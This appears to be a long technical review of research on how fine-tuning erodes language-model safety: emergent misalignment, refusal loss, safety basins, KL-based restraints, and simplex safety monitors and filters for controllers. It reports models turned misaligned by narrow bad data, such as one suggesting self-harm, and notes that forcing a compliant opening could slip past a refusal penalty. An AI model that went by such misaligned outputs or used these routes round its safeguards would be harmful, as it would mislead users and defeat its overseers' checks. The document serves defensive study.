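Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in other areas too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One model suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026). Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised this to 4%, and fine-tuning on subtly bad medical advice raised it to about 20%.

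A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can become misaligned on other topics too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment fits the training data better than the narrow kind, survives disturbances to the weights better, and takes a smaller change to the weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted the bad data more closely. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. A developer therefore can't count on ordinary training to find the narrow solution.

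The size of the effect depends on seemingly unimportant details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost at once, mostly because their answers differed in length from those in the bad examples. With lengths equalised, further training could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Refusals tend to be short, so length may also have contributed to the ten-example repair that Guo and colleagues report.

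### Small updates are not always safe

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices, to each chosen weight matrix. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in the first thin matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, and the effect also appears in models with only half a billion weights. Kaczér and colleagues add that such changes need to affect only a few layers.

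A low rank limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far they move. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested a limit on distance by training a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to the aligned ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the aligned weights fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2, so a distance limit of 1 would have ruled out that update and allowed the harmful one.

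They also tested whether forbidding a few directions of change would prevent the harm. In each trial they made a rank-1 change, fixing one of its two vectors at random values and training only the other. The model regained its harmful abilities every time, so blocking a short list of harmful directions would leave many others open.

LoRA offers some protection in practice. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the Llama model with 10,000 refusals gave unsafe answers to 11.0% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 everyday examples, compared with 59.6% after full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 31.2%. The same increase in examples raised Qwen's LoRA figure from 2.5% to 16.7%.

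### The safety basin

In 2024, ShengYun Peng and colleagues moved the weights of aligned models in random directions and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers. Safety stayed about the same up to a certain distance and then fell sharply. They called the region within that distance a safety basin because a plot of the results has a flat floor and steep walls.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that an aligned model's weights can move further in some directions than in others before the model becomes unsafe. An envelope defined by a single distance would therefore not fit every direction equally well. They defined the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned version. They then measured how far they could move the aligned model before it became unsafe, both along this direction and along one that harmful training takes.

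| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.005 |

The basin is 13 to 67 times as long in one direction as in the other. Unlike a certified region, it has been measured only along chosen lines, so the points between those lines could be unsafe.

AsFT is meant to keep training inside the basin. It splits each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, and adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the perpendicular part. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples of news classification, with 0% to 20% of them harmful. On average, the model gave harmful answers 21.5% of the time after ordinary training and 4.1% after AsFT, with about the same classification accuracy. When the training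 task was school mathematics and 10% of the examples were harmful, AsFT reduced harmful answers from 56.0% to 14.4%.

These results do not show that the alignment direction itself matters. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosine (0 for perpendicular, 1 for parallel) between the alignment direction and a harmful update was about 0.0006, and for a random direction it was about 0.008. If the penalty on perpendicular movement treats the alignment direction as a single line, as these cosines do, it covers nearly all of any such update and works much like a penalty on distance. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the alignment direction, which left harmful answers common, but a penalty on any one direction among billions would hardly restrict training. The baselines include no plain distance penalty,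 although one of them, Lisa, contains a related term.

The method also assumes that developers can separate the weight directions that matter for safety from those a new task needs. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe and colleagues argue that safety has no linearly distinct subspace. Guo and colleagues found that refusals are sensitive to fewer weight directions than science knowledge is. Both findings can be true, because other tasks may also use a direction that strongly affects refusals. Blocking changes along that direction would then protect safety but hinder learning.

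Because the basin has steep walls, another approach is to leave out the training examples that call for the largest weight changes. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked 15,000 harmless examples by the size of this change, or gradient, and trained on 3,000 of them. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 2.1% of the time before training, 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on a selection from the middle of the range. Many of the high-gradient examples called for a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one. Clipping large gradients alone was not enough. Selecting examples this way lowers the risk of leaving the basin but sets no limit on the final model.

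### Five restraints on training

Kaczér and colleagues compared five methods that a company could build into a fine-tuning service:

- A KL penalty discourages the model from changing its output probabilities on the fine-tuning data.
- LDIFS, a feature-distance penalty, discourages changes in the network's internal signals.
- Preventive steering adds a signal associated with "evil" answers during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves. Developers remove the signal afterwards.
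- Inoculation prompting has a similar aim but uses words. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful examples into the training data. In the best version, developers choose examples that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned one does, and leave out refusals.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad examples from four fields: code, law, medicine and security. The first two columns of the table average the results over the four fields. The second column measures whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, to test whether the method lets customers teach unusual things. The last two columns report accuracy on two harmless tasks, arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped (averaged over three levels of difficulty) and answering questions in Faroese,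 a language with about 70,000 speakers.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training field | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
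| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators at all. It did not hinder learning Faroese, even though the model started from zero there too, perhaps because swapped operators contradict what the base model predicts with high confidence, whereas Faroese mostly adds to its existing abilities. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would block learning on real tasks.

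Preventive steering did best against broad misalignment but sharply reduced accuracy in a reinforcement learning test. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a three-billion-weight model's accuracy in school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With steering at the strength used in the main experiments, accuracy fell to 38%. With the KL penalty, it was only three points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Interleaving 5% of selected examples gave the best balance overall, though the model's answers were incoherent more often than with the KL penalty. Interleaving adds good examples but does not limit how far the model can move. Most of these scores come from a single training run.

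A KL penalty may protect alignment only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that misalignment spreads again after very little training without the penalty. This is consistent with their finding that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and fits the data better. A company that applies the penalty in one round of fine-tuning and then runs an unrestricted round could lose the alignment that the first round preserved.

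### How training can curve into sensitive weights

A natural defence is to check whether an update points in a direction that matters for safety. Most updates to a large model should pass, because if 1,000 of three billion directions matter, a random update has on average only one three-millionth of its squared length in them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can start with updates that pass this check and still end up changing the weights that matter for safety.

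Like Batra and colleagues, they estimate the loss of alignment from a weight change u as ½uᵀFu, with the sensitivity matrix F measured on safety prompts. Their argument needs three conditions:

- A few directions account for almost all of the sensitivity in F.
- At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to those directions.
- The fine-tuning loss curves in such a way that the gradient turns towards them as training proceeds.

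Suppose a model has only two weights, *x* and *s*, which both start at zero. Safety depends only on *s*, and the alignment loss is ½λ*s*². The fine-tuning loss is −*x* − *cxs*, where *c* is positive. At the start, gradient descent changes only *x*, so the update looks harmless. But once *x* is above zero, raising *s* also reduces the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *s* is about *ct*²/2. The alignment loss is then about λ*c*²*t*⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

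The general argument has the same form. If *g* is the initial gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights after time *t* have moved by

−*tg* + (*t*²/2)H*g* + smaller terms.

The first term has almost no effect on safety because *g* is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. The second term can point along them, so movement in those directions grows with *t*². The alignment loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with *t*⁴. Springer and colleagues think this explains why safety can seem stable for a while and then fail quickly. If the first gradient already points along the sensitive directions, the loss grows with *t*² from the start.

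### How far the theorem reaches

Springer and colleagues describe this outcome as inevitable under their three conditions, but their proof does not establish that. They subtract a remainder that can grow as fast as *t*³ and then drop it, although *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. At *t* = 0.1, for example, *t*³ is 0.001 and *t*⁴ is 0.0001.

A small change to the two-weight example shows that the gap matters. Suppose the safe weights lie along a curve, so that the alignment loss is ½λ(*s* − *cx*²/2)². All three conditions still hold, but training follows the curve so closely that the loss grows only with the eighth power of time. The paper's other version of the theorem, for sensitive directions that rotate during training, excludes this example because it requires the rotation to be small compared with the turning of the gradient. The main result has no such requirement. The theorem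 is best read as describing a way safety can fail.

It also concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no restrictions, and holds only for an unspecified short time. The argument is therefore a reason not to approve an update on the basis that its first step looks safe, but it is not a reason to reject projection onto a certified region. It also does not directly rule out a method that removes the sensitive part of every gradient, since this would hold *s* at zero. Such a method fails if the sensitive directions change and it keeps using the old ones.

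The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Using approximations to F small enough for a GPU, they confirmed that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. They also calculated an overlap score, which estimates how far each finished update had moved into those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score generally separated harmless datasets from damaging ones. However, it did not clearly distinguish between 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had chosen because they weaken safety and 100 random examples from the same source. On LLaMA, training on the chosen instructions raised the harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for the random examples.

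The overlap score did not predict harm for LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which make the original measurements of F less reliable. They did not measure how strongly the gradient turned, because this takes too much computation for models of this size, and they did not test the fourth-power law. They state that every kind of fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's rating was 1.10, essentially the same as before, after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or on mathematics.

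The overlap score also requires the finished update, so it can help developers screen a model before release but not identify safe datasets before fine-tuning.

### Measuring divergence on safety prompts

One lemma in the paper has a direct use for an envelope. Springer and colleagues define the quality of a model's alignment as the average logarithm of the probability it gives to ideal answers. They assume that on safety prompts the base model's answers already follow the ideal distribution exactly. The drop in quality after an update is then

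average over safety prompts of KL(base ‖ updated).

The drop is the average of ln(base probability / updated probability) over ideal answers. If the base model produces exactly those answers, this average is, by definition, the KL divergence.

The lemma matters because developers often compute KL penalties on other prompts. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on mathematics, and the update leaves the answers to mathematics prompts almost unchanged but lowers the probability of refusing a harmful request from 0.99 to 0.50. On the mathematics prompts, the divergence is close to zero. On harmful requests, it is at least

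0.99 · ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.50) ≈ 0.64 nats.

A penalty that uses only the mathematics data would not detect the change. The KL penalty in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues also uses only the training data. It may have worked because their bad examples changed the model in the training field and elsewhere at the same time. The penalty also halved the narrow behaviour that the data taught.

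With the right prompts, a limit on divergence guarantees a minimum refusal rate. If the base model refuses 99% of the time and the average divergence over whole answers is at most 0.01 nats, the updated model refuses at least about 96.9% of the time. This holds even if the base model is not ideal. Putting the base model first in the divergence formula also lets developers sample answers from it once and compute their probabilities under each new update.

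The figure applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample, so it may not cover a new way of disguising a harmful request. It's also an average, and when the base model comes first in the divergence, it gives very weak protection against failures that originally occurred one time in a million. A penalty of this kind also preserves any faults in the base model, since correcting them counts as divergence.

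Two sets of experiments support choosing prompts from outside the fine-tuning task. In an earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo and Ed Turner trained models on bad medical advice with a KL penalty that preserved behaviour in other fields. The models learned to give bad medical advice but did not become misaligned on general questions. This worked for both rank-1 adapters and larger ones. The penalty did not directly conflict with the training data, so the models could still learn the task.

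In the other experiments, Lu and colleagues applied a related penalty to harmful requests. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final internal state and a fixed vector for that token, so two models with the same final state and the same vectors give the same probabilities. They recorded the aligned model's final state at the end of each of eight harmful requests, then penalised the squared distance between the current state and the recorded one during fine-tuning.

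They trained Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. On average, the model gave harmful answers 70.7% of the time after ordinary training and 5.7% after training with the penalty. Task performance was practically the same (78.1% and 78.2%). With earlier defences that restrict weights, gradients or internal signals, 52% to 63% of answers were harmful. A single recorded request was enough to keep the rate of harmful answers below 10%. In a longer run, the rate rose above 30% within ten passes through the data under existing defences, while this one remained effective for all 50.

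Such a small set of requests is surprisingly effective, given that the penalty directly controls only the first token of each answer. Guo and colleagues found that an apologetic opening alone restored many refusals, which may explain why. Someone who can force the model to begin with a compliant phrase may therefore get past the part of the answer that the penalty protects. The tests used deliberately harmful data, and there is no proof that the method works on every harmful request. Like EWC, it relies on a penalty and sets no hard limit.

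### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Some evidence suggests that divergence on the new task does help predict forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different methods and settings and tested what predicted how much each had forgotten. The best predictor was KL(base ‖ updated), averaged over prompts from the new task. The size of the weight change and the rank of the gradients did not predict forgetting consistently.

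The researchers first studied a small image network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so the network could solve the task by shifting probability slightly among the digits it already favoured or by moving it all to the digit 0. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks' outputs on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers worked out which correct labels required the least divergence and trained on those, the network forgot less than with any other method tested, including reinforcement learning.

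Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Divergence from the original model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than training on fixed answers, even without a KL penalty. It trains the model on its own answers, so the model tends to end up close to where it started.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting (lost performance on other tasks), which accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. More divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The divergence estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation.

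Neither result is much evidence about refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, programming and following instructions. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 100 everyday examples, its score on science questions it had been trained to answer fell by about five points, while unsafe answers rose by more than 60 points. A limit on change chosen to preserve general ability could therefore allow a serious loss of safety. An envelope also needs an upper limit on the damage, but even a strong correlation predicts only the typical damage.

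Bach and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they report both divergence from the aligned model and the success rate of attacks.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: divergence | Qwen2.5-7B: successful attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: divergence | Llama-3.1-8B: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.25 | 18.4% | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Random | 0.23 | 12.7% | 0.11 | 9.8% |
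| Middle of the range | 0.17 | 5.8% | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Within each model, less divergence went with fewer successful attacks, although three versions of each are too few to establish a rule. Attacks on Llama succeeded 15.1% of the time at a divergence of 0.14, compared with 5.8% for Qwen at a higher divergence of 0.17. A limit of 0.17 seemed acceptable for Qwen but would have allowed all three versions of Llama, so developers would have to set the limit separately for each model by testing its safety at several levels of divergence.

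## Simplex switching and verified fallback controllers

The simplex architecture puts no limit on the learned policy. Its monitor switches control to a verified fallback controller in time to keep the system safe, so the guarantee holds after any policy update. This guarantee requires an accurate model of the physical system and a fallback that works whenever it has to take over.

### Sha's design

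Engineers developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s to make upgrades less risky. Factories and armed forces were keeping outdated hardware and software because a faulty replacement could stop production or disable critical equipment. Lui Sha set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

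Sorting a list is an easy case. A fast but complicated program sorts the list, and a short routine checks the result. If the check fails, a slow program with a proof of correctness does the job again. A moving vehicle may not get a second attempt, so the monitor has to judge each command before the vehicle carries it out. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe the parts of such a system:

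- The advanced controller performs the task well but has no proof of safety. Here, it is the learned policy.
- The fallback controller may perform the task badly or not at all, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in certain states.
- The recoverable region is the set of those states. It contains no unsafe state, and the system never leaves it while the fallback is in control.
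- The switching rule gives control to the fallback whenever the advanced controller's next command could take the system out of the recoverable region.

### A braking example

Suppose a learned policy is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². At speed *v*, the car needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. The recoverable region is every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is at least the stopping distance.

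The monitor cannot wait until the gap is 40 metres, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds. In that time the policy might accelerate at up to 2 m/s², which would take the car 2.01 metres further and raise its speed to 20.2 m/s. The monitor must therefore switch when the gap falls to

2.01 + 20.2²/10 ≈ 42.8 metres.

Slow checks are costly. If the monitor checked only once a second, it would have to switch at 69.4 metres.

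A monitor that checks the policy's command before the car carries it out can often wait longer before switching to the fallback. If the command is to coast for the next 0.1 seconds, a gap of 42 metres is enough. If the command is to brake at full force, 40 metres is enough, because the fallback would do the same. Phan and colleagues explain that engineers can either shrink the recoverable region by the largest change possible in one step or have the monitor simulate the proposed command. When the system's response is uncertain, the monitor can instead compute every state that might follow.

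On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor would have to switch at

2.01 + 20.2²/6 ≈ 70 metres.

If the monitor still uses the figure for a dry road, it switches at 42.8 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The monitor and the fallback have both worked as designed, but the proof assumed braking at 5 m/s² and does not apply to the wet road. Engineers could design for the wet road from the start, but then the fallback would take over from the policy 27 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one.

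### Why the guarantee survives any update

Let R be the recoverable region and f(*s*, *a*) the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s*. The proof has three steps:

- The system starts in R.
- If the policy proposes an action *a* for which f(*s*, *a*) is in R, the monitor allows it, and the next state is in R.
- If f(*s*, *a*) is outside R, the fallback acts instead, and the next state is in R because the fallback never leaves it.

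The system therefore stays in R, which contains no unsafe states. This holds whatever actions the policy proposes, so it doesn't depend on the policy's weights or training data. A policy rewritten by an attacker would be just as safe as the original, although it might never complete the task. Unlike this approach, the certified boxes of Anisimov and colleagues need no monitor, but they do restrict training.

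The update must not change or disrupt the rest of the system. If it retrains a network that both the policy and the monitor use to interpret camera images, the monitor may misjudge the gap. An updated policy could also freeze or crash the monitor's computer. For this reason, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, suggest giving unverified controllers their own hardware and a time limit for each answer.

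Perception is a weak point even without an update. Zheng and colleagues make simplex switching the runtime layer of their proposal for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. They warn that sensor noise and uncertain perception inevitably affect the description of the surroundings that later checks rely on. They want perception components to signal when their output is uncertain instead of passing on a guess. In the braking example, a correct rule for switching at 42.8 metres doesn't help if the car's sensors report a gap of 60 metres when the actual gap is 40.

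### Retraining the policy after a failure

In the original design, the fallback stays in control after a switch until someone re-enables the advanced controller. Neural Simplex retrains the policy and then hands control back. While the fallback is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions, which the system does not carry out. A simulator predicts where each action would have led, and reinforcement learning penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The policy changes while the system is in use, and the switching rule covers every version.

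If the fallback hands control back too early, control could switch rapidly between it and the policy. Phan and colleagues tested one solution on a simulated rover that drives among round obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of the nearest obstacle. That distance includes 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. The policy gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

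The rover ran from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and stayed in control long enough for about 71,000 retraining updates. In a further test, the policy ran without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. It got into a situation that called for the fallback in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for another three million samples helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations that the rover had met. The rover still needs its fallback because of the eight remaining failures.

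A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin cannot be removed once delivered, so the fallback turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained policy. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When they tested the policies without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, the original reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. The guarantee covers only dangerously low blood sugar, because turning off the pump cannot lower high blood sugar.

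### Runtime checks instead of a verified fallback

Many good controllers are too complicated for anyone to verify in advance. Black-Box Simplex can use one of these as the fallback, because it checks each emergency plan just before the system might need it. At every step:

- The learned policy proposes the next command.
- An unverified planner adds a sequence of commands that should leave the system permanently safe, for example by bringing it to a stop.
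- A checker predicts what the whole plan would do. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it in place of the old one.
- The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

When a new plan fails the check or arrives too late, the system continues with the old plan, which has already passed. Safety therefore requires only a correct checker and a safe plan at the start. Developers can update the policy and the planner without a new proof, and the system stays safe even if either is wrong. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the checker always accepts it.

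They first tested the method on simulated robots that had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With twelve robots, the checker rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve reached the other side, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

In the next simulation, groups of F-16 fighter aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The planner used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. The table compares these networks on their own with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

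| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but took the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With fifteen, Black-Box Simplex produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

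The half-foot margin in the last case would not hold outside the simulation, because the checker predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them, while real aircraft meet gusts and never match a model exactly. For seven of the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also computed every position that sensor noise or small disturbances might lead to, which took about two milliseconds. The aircraft tests did not include this calculation.

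### Switching with a barrier certificate

For many systems, the recoverable region has no simple formula like the car's stopping distance. Designers can instead use a barrier certificate, a function *h* of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and, once positive, stays positive as long as the fallback is in control. Every state with a positive *h* is therefore recoverable.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, turn such a function into a switching rule. The monitor uses a Taylor expansion to predict the value of *h* one time step ahead if the system follows the policy's command. It then subtracts λ, an upper limit on the prediction's error, and switches to the fallback if

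predicted *h* − λ ≤ 0.

The limit λ is valid only within a certain range of states, so the monitor also switches if the system could leave that range during the step. Damare and colleagues prove that this rule catches every command that would lead to an unsafe or unrecoverable state. Evaluating the rule takes much less computation than computing all the states the system could reach.

They tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where the output voltage of the solar panels had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. To see whether the monitor would switch too early, they used a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched after 127.4 time steps, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have passed its upper limit at 130.2 steps. Switching this late lets the system benefit from the learned policy, which brought the voltage to its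 target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback.

In 100 ordinary runs of the learned policy, the monitor never had to intervene. Damare and colleagues then searched for small changes to the policy's input that would make it issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states in each of three network configurations, they found 19 such changes. All 19 led to a violation when the policy ran alone, and none did with the monitor. Retraining the policy while the fallback was in control removed all of these weaknesses, but only if the fallback kept control for long enough. When it handed back control after about seven time steps, the earliest they tried, the retrained policy was still vulnerable to some of these changes.

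The proof applies to a set of equations that Damare and colleagues wrote for the microgrid, but the tests ran on a more realistic simulator. In the configuration used for the voltage test, the equations and the simulator differed by at most 0.08%, and the monitor switched 0.46% below the limit, so the mismatch probably did no harm. The value of λ is less certain because they calculated it with MATLAB's fmincon routine, which, as Mehmood and colleagues note, is not guaranteed to find the true optimum. If λ is too small, the monitor could switch too late.

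### Adding a trainable network to the fallback

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao and Borrelli, December 2025) makes the fallback part of the policy by freezing a certified fallback controller and adding a trainable network's output to its commands. The network's last layer starts with zero weights, so the combined policy initially behaves exactly like the fallback. LoRA adapters also start at zero and leave the original model unchanged until training begins.

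Training then changes only the added network, and each update must keep the system moving toward its target. Let V(*s*) be the total cost that the fallback would incur from state *s* to the target. The combined controller may choose a different action from the fallback's, even a more costly one, as long as V falls at every step. The system then keeps approaching the target without having to switch to the fallback, which could still bring it there from any state along the way.

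To find safe updates, the method measures safety at several recent settings of the weights and estimates how quickly safety could change between them. It then projects the proposed update onto the region that is safe according to this estimate. In the main experiment, the controller had to bring a moving object to rest at a target while learning to imitate a malicious expert. The trained controller came to behave more like the expert but still reached the target from states where the fallback succeeded and the expert failed.

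This method requires the condition on V to hold in every state, but Cao and Borrelli test it only on a grid of 50 positions and 50 speeds. Neighbouring grid points are about 0.6 units apart, and the check would miss a failure between them. The estimate of how quickly safety can change is also a guess, which the method raises after it proves too low. The design has no filter, so nothing intervenes if a bad update passes the check. The fallback's command is still part of every action, but the added network's output can outweigh it.

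### Whether policies come to depend on a filter

A simplex monitor is one kind of safety filter. Developers often leave a filter on during training so that the policy can explore without causing damage, but the policy may then never learn to act safely without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. After training, every agent attempted its task with and without the filter.

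Agents sometimes came to depend on the filter they were trained with. The clearest case was two-dimensional docking with a filter that simulates the fallback's path before deciding whether to switch. Agents trained with this filter docked successfully 92% of the time when it was on and 34% when it was off. A small penalty each time the filter intervened narrowed the gap, to 73% with the filter and 46% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the filter (89%) and without it (92%). Results could also differ between agents whose training differed only in the random seed.

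The results for a second filter, which uses a predefined safe region, show that task success can be misleading. All the agents in the table learned two-dimensional docking with PPO. The filter was meant to enforce speed limits, including one that tightens as the spacecraft approaches its target.

| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over a speed limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
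| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, learning from corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Agents that trained with the filter and no penalty docked almost as often once the filter was removed, but they broke a speed limit in two thirds of their steps. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether agents still need the filter. Adding a penalty for unsafe behaviour reduced these violations, and it worked about as well for agents that had never trained with a filter. Hamilton and colleagues therefore recommend always penalising unsafe behaviour and adding a filter if training itself has to be safe.

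In the last row, the training algorithm treated the filter's corrected commands as the agent's own. Phan and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained policies to balance a pendulum. When training replaced every dangerous command with the fallback's, the finished policies issued a dangerous command in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. Policies that were penalized for their own dangerous commands completed all 1,000 tests, each 500 steps long. The first group probably failed to learn because their training data never showed what their own dangerous commands would have led to.

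However, learning from corrected commands sometimes works. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, agents trained this way with SAC, an algorithm that can learn from stored data, balanced the pendulum for the full 200 steps without the filter. Those trained with PPO averaged only 65 steps.

### When a filter hides a loss of safe behaviour

Dependence on a filter is a particular concern after an update, because the filter can hide that the delivery robot no longer avoids the stairwell by itself. The robot still delivers its parcels, but only the filter now keeps it off the stairs, and it will go down them if the filter fails or somebody turns it off. Cao and Borrelli similarly object that a filter can keep a system safe in use, but the policy behind it remains uncertified and may rely on the filter being active.

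Owners can detect the change by counting how often the filter intervenes. In the docking experiment, the filter intervened in 242 of 349 steps for agents trained without a penalty, compared with about 1 of 710 for those trained with one. Testing the policy in simulation with the filter off would also reveal the difference. Neither method restores the lost behaviour, but a sudden rise in interventions after an update shows that the policy has become less safe.

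### Whether a filter has to cost performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a safety filter need not limit how well a policy can learn its task, although many researchers have assumed that it does. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which some controller could keep it safe forever. Any policy that is nearly optimal with this filter in place performs nearly as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

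A perfect filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any other policy, once filtered, behaves like some safe policy, so it can't earn more than the best one. Training with the filter therefore has the same best possible result as training among safe policies only. The theorem also requires bounded rewards, a safe starting state, and an environment and filter that don't change over time. It concerns only the end result and doesn't guarantee that training will be fast.

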